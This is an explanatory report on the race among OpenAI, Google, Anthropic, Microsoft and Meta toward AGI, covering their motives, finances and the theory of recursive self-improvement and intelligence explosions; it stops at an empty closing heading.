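# The race to artificial general intelligence among US companies: self-improving AI, the first mover's lead and the disputed definition of AGI

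## The companies, the goal and the argument for getting there first

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could do most of the work that people do with their heads. Definitions differ on how many tasks such a system must handle and how well, so people who agree about what today's AI can do still disagree about whether AGI is far off, close or already here.

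The US companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are spending heavily to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it. One argument for hurrying is that AI good enough at AI research would help build better AI, which would be better still at the research, and that the first company to have such a system would pull away from the others.

### The five companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and became famous for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its newest models date from November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's models are all called Claude, and OpenAI compared Astra with Claude Fable 5.2.

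Google builds its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, its AI lab. The lab's founder, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control in 2026 to concentrate on AGI as chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Microsoft, which sells software and rents out computing power, entered the race by backing OpenAI and now trains its own models under the name MAI. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 it gathered its AI work into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

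These companies compete, but they also own stakes in and buy from one another. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, once relied on OpenAI alone but now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Google has invested in Anthropic. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such stakes hedges because a big company whose own AI work disappoints still owns part of another company's.

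The closest of these partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, has loosened. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that a revised agreement leaves Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By August the head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, Ali Farhadi, was telling Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was the long-term mission. But Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI, so it would still gain if OpenAI finished far ahead of everyone, even though it would lose as a competitor.

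### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only about 80 billion (roughly 3%) are active at any one step. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. It allows a model to be very large without being equally expensive to run.

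Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. An algorithm compares each prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction a little better. After a great many repetitions, the network has learned much of the structure of its data. Developers then train it to be useful by showing it worked examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, and setting it problems with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test.

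All of this takes compute, or computing power, from many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Companies need compute to train models, run them for customers and test research ideas, and a chip busy with one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. Efficiency is therefore valuable, and the purpose of AI research is to get a better model from the same chips or an equally good one from fewer. For example, 凤凰网 reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the pretrained model underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute. The comparison was private, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2.

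Researchers find such improvements mostly by experiment. They can rarely predict from theory which change to the data, the network or the training procedure will help, so they try many changes on small models, then test the ones that work on a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

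AI agents now do part of both. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It can run a program, read the error message, change the program, run it again, and hand parts of the job to other agents. At Anthropic, for example, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

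AI research suits AI agents unusually well because nearly all of it happens on a computer, whereas new drugs have to be tested on patients and new aircraft in wind tunnels.

### Superintelligence and self-improvement

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. Companies also use this term loosely. Microsoft says it is aiming for "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman describes as "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". He contrasts this with an unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy.

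Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving or building its successor, which then does the same. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase became popular on social media in June 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. Companies use this term in different ways too. Some count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job unaided, according to the Associated Press's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency that self-improvement in the looser sense has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to help write the code for the next. "Full" RSI, with no human direction, has not happened.

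An intelligence explosion is a period in which self-improvement makes AI progress faster and faster. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. In September 2026, several of the field's pioneers warned that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

### Four claims in one argument

The case for racing consists of four linked claims, though people often present it as the single idea that whoever gets self-improving AI first wins.

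1. AI can do AI research.
2. The resulting speed-up feeds on itself.
3. The gains stay with whoever is first.
4. The resulting lead is decisive.

Each can be true while the next is false.

A company whose agents can do most of its research will develop models faster than before, but its pace will not necessarily keep increasing. If each new generation of models used to take twelve months and AI doubles the pace of research, the next generation takes six. If the new model helps researchers no more than the old one did, every later generation also takes six months. The pace keeps increasing only if each model speeds up research more than the last, so that the gap shrinks from six months to four, then to three, and so on. Whether that happens depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find and on the parts of the process that AI does not speed up. Anthropic has already met one such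 obstacle, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

If progress at one company does accelerate, its rivals might still share in the gains. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Axios reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start a company that will automate machine-learning research. Rivals can also benefit from the leader's models. If a company sells its best coding agent, its competitors' engineers can use it too, and a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. A leader could respond by keeping its strongest models to itself. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company did. But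 holding back its best product would also mean giving up revenue that pays for its chips, and it is not clear how long any company could afford that.

A lead can also last without being decisive. A company might stay a year ahead for a decade and simply be very profitable. In its strong form, the argument is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower or shut out all rivals. Much better AI would not be enough by itself, because its holder would still need time to turn it into factories, medicines, weapons or customers. Anthropic, which thinks full recursive self-improvement is plausible, concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

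The argument requires all four claims to be true, so it can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of about 24%. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the probabilities. Even a one-in-four chance that a competitor will end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world is enough to alarm a board of directors, and fear of that outcome can shape what companies do whether or not all four claims are true. Anthropic says that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. One obstacle it lists is that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

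Companies also have reasons to compete that don't depend on the four claims. AI is a product, and better or cheaper AI wins customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut the price by 20% from that of the previous Astra model, to $8 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer puts in and $40 for every million that come out. It also advertised a score 5.5 points above that of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Phone makers compete in the same way, without any theory of intelligence explosions. Microsoft's wish to depend less on its suppliers is also an ordinary business motive. Heavy spending on AI is therefore poor evidence that a company believes the argument for racing. The companies' motives differ, and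 most have several at once.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The claim about AI doing AI research has by far the most evidence of the four. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this does not mean eight times as much research was being done. Kwa (2026), of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate depends on assumptions about code quality and on standard economic models, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

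AI took over coding first, and the other parts of AI research are now following. In August 2026, Claude collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development and was "leading" 26% of it, up from 1% in March, according to company figures in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the Associated Press reported.

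People still set the direction. They choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Anthropic explains the difference by comparing it to the stages of an employee's career. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and must work out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude now does the first two kinds of work, often very well, but remains well behind people at the third.

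Observers disagree about how much that remaining gap matters. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Others reply that choosing the right problem was always the hard part. Anthropic responds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this kind of work well.

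## Why OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta pursue AGI

All five companies say that AGI, or something beyond it, would do enormous good. They differ in what they would earn from it, which existing business they have to protect, and which rivals they fear losing to.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI. Many of their early emails are public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who later left, sued the company and its leaders, and OpenAI published more of them in reply. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that the mission would be to "create the first general AI and use it for ...". He proposed that a foundation own the technology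 and use it for the good of the world.

Google had bought the AI lab DeepMind the year before. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders feared that one person or company would control AGI, and they soon had the same fear about each other. When Musk sought control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI in 2017, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied that he had had enough and stopped promising money. He left the board in February 2018.

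Money also caused trouble at OpenAI. A draft of its December 2015 launch announcement described a nonprofit with no obligation to make a financial return. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the lab had to go from 600 AI chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that there was reason to believe AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. Andrej Karpathy, who was then working for Musk at Tesla, warned in January 2018 that OpenAI was running through its cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He added that OpenAI might be helping Google by publishing its research, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". OpenAI instead set up a for-profit arm and accepted investment from Microsoft.

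Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's original mission. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury in California found that he had waited too long to sue (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI abandoned that mission.

In June 2026, Altman set three goals for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026): to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate economic growth and to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The personal AGI is close to the "individual empowerment" of 2015, but is now also a product. The automated researcher would put the argument for racing into practice.

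### Google

DeepMind began in 2010 as a scientific project. Hassabis has long described AGI as a tool for answering questions in every other science, and his work is consistent with that view. He won a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, and he runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to discover drugs.

Google could afford to fund AI research for years without needing a return. In a 2018 email, Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, when its parent company, Alphabet, was making a profit of about $20 billion. Since the arrival of chatbots, Google has needed the research to protect its existing business. It earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a person who gets a full answer from ChatGPT has less reason to search. Google also rents out computing power through its cloud business, and customers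 increasingly choose a cloud for the AI models they can use on it.

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026 but stayed on as its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Hassabis told staff that he was changing jobs because AGI was close, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Hassabis would give his full attention to shaping its future, according to Euronext. Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

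Outsiders had a less flattering explanation for Demis Hassabis stepping aside as CEO of Google DeepMind. Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and a new version of Gemini planned for June had still not come out when the change was announced, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about research such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes him and notes that Google did not attribute the change to any delay.

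The two explanations are compatible. If Hassabis thinks that AGI needs ideas beyond today's coding agents, and Google's customers want better coding agents now, it makes sense to give the two jobs to different people. The split does suggest that Google's scientific and commercial aims had begun to diverge. But coding is also the skill that most speeds up AI research, so a company that falls behind on it could fall behind on AGI as well.

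### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would build the same technology more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why he is building a technology he thinks is dangerous. He trained as a biologist and went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than anything else. He argues that several organisations can build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and that how dangerous it turns out to be depends on the choices of the people who build it. In his view, a careful company at the frontier can influence those choices because rivals can adopt its published safety methods and have to compete with it for staff.

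Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says it means making good practices attractive enough that competitors copy them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

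Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that a leading company also speeds up everyone else. He concedes that the strategy works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for being in front. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. That could be worth it if the "top" were safe enough, but he thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate".

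The disagreement is partly about how much danger careful work can remove. Amodei believes it can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement is also about how much safer Anthropic makes other companies and how much sooner it makes powerful AI arrive, neither of which anyone has measured. As evidence that Anthropic makes others safer, Amodei offers his recruiting story and says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Anthropic has also given its rivals a target, which may speed up their work. OpenAI, for example, advertises its newest model by comparing it with Claude.

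Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, although he now wants laws that would slow it down. He thinks that a halt is infeasible, that the benefits are too great to give up and that authoritarian states must not reach AGI first.

Anthropic's commercial reasons are easier to see in its S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. It had made a related case to investors in 2023. A month after the filing, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently want AI to do most of its research and want a law that keeps people in charge. But Anthropic's shareholders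 have now invested in a plan that depends on going quite far towards automating research, and they will scrutinise any future decision to hold back.

### Microsoft

For several years Microsoft's plan for AGI was to own a large part of OpenAI. It invested $13 billion from 2019 onwards and held 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company by March 2026, according to Bulios' *OpenAI's IPO century*. But Fortune (2025) reported that its contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind before he joined Microsoft, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of that size. Some of Microsoft's rights also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

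The companies renegotiated in 2025, and in November Suleyman announced a superintelligence team of his own. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, says his "humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems that tend to specialise in one field. His best example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge for doctors. Doctors solved about 20% at most. He also imagines a cheap AI companion for everyone and cheap clean energy before 2040.

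Suleyman argues for limits because nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee the safety of a system that is meant to keep getting smarter than its makers. He prefers to build narrower systems, which are easier to contain. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster than the kind he wants to build.

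Suleyman says that Microsoft rejects talk of a race to AGI. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) nevertheless interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up, and the company's later actions support that reading. To depend less on OpenAI, Microsoft needs models that can do the general office work OpenAI's models do in Copilot, which a model specialized in medical diagnosis could not do. MAI-Base-2, the very large model Microsoft announced in October 2026, looks like the next step any other frontier company would take. Suleyman's essay also promises AI that will "support and grow human roles, not take them away", which is hard to reconcile with his prediction, reported in a Fortune headline, that AI will automate all white-collar work within 18 months.

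Microsoft has also hedged its bet on OpenAI by backing Anthropic. It sells Claude through its cloud and joined a group of technology companies that agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relays a CNBC report. Google, also in the group, already had a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

### Meta

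Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in a short letter of July 30, 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said others in the industry want to use it centrally to automate all valuable work and leave people to live on a "dole" of what it produces. Meta's aim, he wrote, was to give everyone a superintelligence of their own that knows them well and helps with their personal goals, mainly through devices such as glasses that can see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears.

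The letter predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", which suits Meta's business. Meta sells advertising on social networks and has no office software to defend. It also wants people to use its glasses, because it now reaches them through phones that run Apple's and Google's software.

Meta also had a reputation with investors to protect. *Meta*, published by the research firm Forrester on the day of the letter, argued that AI would help Meta remain a growth company if a pending antitrust case or changing attitudes to social media damaged its apps. In Forrester's 2025 survey, 52% of US adults who use the internet felt more negative about social media than they had a year earlier. Forrester also noted that Meta had reinvented itself once before, as a company devoted to the metaverse, a shared virtual world.

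To catch up, Meta paid more than $14 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new superintelligence unit. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, some of them with pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. The results so far look modest. According to a 2026 Fortune headline, Zuckerberg said that over 10 million people had used Muse, Meta's new AI. By comparison, Meta's apps reach billions of people, and OpenAI had 900 million weekly users by March 2026.

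Zuckerberg also wrote in his letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it released because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its release of open-weight models, which had made its name in AI. The safety concern may well be sincere, but Meta had also just spent billions on catching up and had less reason to give away the result. It is hard to tell from the change of policy which reason mattered more.

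### Who has to raise the money

Google, Microsoft and Meta can fund AI research from their profitable businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors to fund theirs. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) examines them. OpenAI is still private, so its figures mostly come from leaks. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays what the Wall Street Journal's sources said in December, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the latest fundraising.

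| Company | Measure | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue | $13.1 billion | 2025 | Bulios |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue | $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Landymore |
| OpenAI | Operating loss | $13.5 billion | Latest quarter, as of December 2026 | Landymore |
| OpenAI | Projected compute spending through 2030 | $665 billion | March 2026 | Bulios |
| OpenAI | Valuation | $1.25 trillion | November 2026 | Deutscher |
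| Anthropic | Revenue | $16.3 billion | First half of 2026 | Nolan |
| Anthropic | Revenue | $17.0 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Operating loss | $693 million | First half of 2026 | Nolan |
| Anthropic | Compute commitments | About $800 billion | October 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic | Valuation | $1.5 trillion | November 2026 | Landymore |

OpenAI's annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales based on recent ones, had not grown for two months and was 20% lower than the company had hoped. In October OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). The November round was smaller and at a lower price.

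Anthropic became worth more than OpenAI for the first time in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. The company's accounts show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors using notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Its ordinary operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

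OpenAI and Anthropic have planned for much more business than they have. Anthropic's compute commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's projected compute spending was about fifty times its 2025 revenue. These plans make sense only if sales keep growing very fast. AI that can do most office work would be an obvious way to achieve that growth, though the growth doesn't strictly require AGI. So both companies have a strong financial reason to tell investors that AGI is close. Google, Microsoft and Meta have a weaker one, although their shareholders also want to know where the money is going.

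### Rivals and countries

Fear of a rival connects these histories. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they feared Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and by 2026 Google was reorganising its AI lab while trying to keep up with both. Each new company had a reason to think the world would be better off with it in the race, and each gave the others another competitor to worry about. Good intentions did not prevent this and may have made it worse, since people who believe a rival would misuse AGI have a moral reason to hurry as well as a financial one.

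Company leaders cite national advantage less often. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and described a future in which OpenAI would become a for-profit company and later a government project. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states today. Zuckerberg's letter and Suleyman's essay don't mention China. The argument supports having an American company in the lead, but doesn't favor any particular one.

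### Is talk of AGI a sales pitch?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Some suspect more broadly that all five companies talk about AGI because it attracts investors, staff and customers.

The timing of the companies' major statements supports this. Zuckerberg published his letter the day Meta reported its quarterly results. Altman announced his three goals around the time OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it warned about self-improving AI and raised the idea of an industry-wide pause. The timing suggests that the companies expect the subject to help them. It doesn't prove insincerity, because companies like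 to explain themselves when people are paying attention.

The founders' emails are better evidence, because the writers did not expect the public to read them. In them, the founders discussed AGI constantly and seriously, at a time when OpenAI had nothing to sell. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman apologised to Musk and Altman for letting the hope of a financial return within two or three years influence their decisions about who would control AGI. They compared this to the attitude of experts who ignore safety because they don't believe they will build AGI. This would be an odd thing to write to colleagues if AGI were only a slogan. However, some of these emails were also appeals to Musk for money, and both sides in the lawsuit chose what to release with their own case in mind.

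The same emails show how useful the mission was. Musk said that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he was pleased that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. In a 2018 message, Brockman wrote, apparently sincerely in both cases, that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

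Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its section on risks runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). These warnings are hard to interpret, because lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of. A shareholder who loses money will find it harder to sue over a risk the company had disclosed. Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. That would be surprising if the company talked about doom mainly to sell shares, since one would expect the most of such talk in a prospectus.

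At least OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders probably believe what they say about AGI and also profit from saying it, which is a good reason to discount their predictions of when it will arrive. Customers seem to discount them already. OpenAI's sales stalled this autumn despite the promise of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, largely because its newest model disappointed people, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

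## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own development

### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

I. J. Good, the statistician behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and people would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control (quoted in the extract from Nick Bostrom's book on Bookmate).

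Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good assumed that the gains would not shrink like this. He also thought that building the first machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. AI companies have made considerable progress without that understanding by training neural networks on data.

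In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much extra thinking power a system gains when it uses thinking power to improve itself. He wanted each side in the debate to draw its curve for these returns and state which historical facts would refute it. His own evidence included the evolution of human ancestors, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. All of this evidence is indirect, since larger brains didn't make evolution better at evolving and chess programs didn't write their own successors. Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes that a mind can reinvest its abilities in itself, much as a business reinvests profit, and that the returns stay high.

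Bostrom, a philosopher, expressed the question as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant and people supply a constant effort, intelligence grows linearly. If the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its own intelligence, growth becomes exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get shorter only if effort grows faster than intelligence or recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again, even though the system supplies all the effort.

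Bostrom thought that a "fast takeoff" of minutes to days or a "moderate" one of months or years was more likely than a slow one of decades. In one of his examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that he didn't mean this literally. He wrote that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could not stay constant near the physical limits of information processing, and that his equations were only for illustration. Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were stocks of spare hardware and written knowledge that an AI could suddenly exploit. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence 6* found the case for a fast takeoff weak because these were one-off gains that AI had probably used up already.

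The ratio is hard to dispute because it is almost a definition. But it doesn't specify how recalcitrance changes, and intelligence has no agreed unit for measuring the change.

### The software loop

Recent work mostly avoids that problem by counting something else, namely how much compute a given piece of AI work takes. The loop then has five steps:

1. A company trains AI that can do all the work of its AI researchers.
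2. It uses the chips that trained the model to run copies of it. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so there can be a great many copies.
3. The copies look for better software, which here means everything except the chips: network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model.
4. With better software, the same chips can run more copies, or faster ones, or cleverer ones.
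5. This larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, Eth and Davidson (2025) thought the loop could run very fast because no step requires building new chips. They estimated that the compute used to train a frontier model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years.

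A copy may not do as much work as one researcher, though. Recent models do better when they have longer to think. If the first AI able to do all the research needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. The first step also hasn't happened yet, since people at Anthropic still supervise Claude's research.

As the loop runs, the AI workforce grows, but the easy improvements run out. Whether the loop accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory where all progress consists of writing papers. At first its chips can run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers.

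Suppose doubling a workforce of two researchers takes six papers and the next doubling takes 18. The two researchers need three months for the six papers, and the resulting four need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time, because the work triples. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, going from two researchers to four might take three papers and six weeks. The next doubling would then take about five weeks, and later ones would be faster still. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

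Real AI systems also become more capable, so counting copies alone doesn't capture their progress. Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This unit is sensible but hard to measure, because someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

### The slower loops through chips

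AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips that can run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories that make the chips, so AI produces more chips as well as better ones.

The feedback loops in chip design and chip production are slower than the one in software. A software improvement takes effect once a company has trained a model with it, whereas a new chip design must be manufactured, and more production requires new factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, which needs only the software loop, from an "AI-technology" explosion, which also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion, which needs all three loops. AI will probably automate the software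 loop first and chip production last.

The software loop matters most in a race between companies because an AI company could run it alone. The chip loops involve suppliers that also sell to its rivals.

### A formula for the loop

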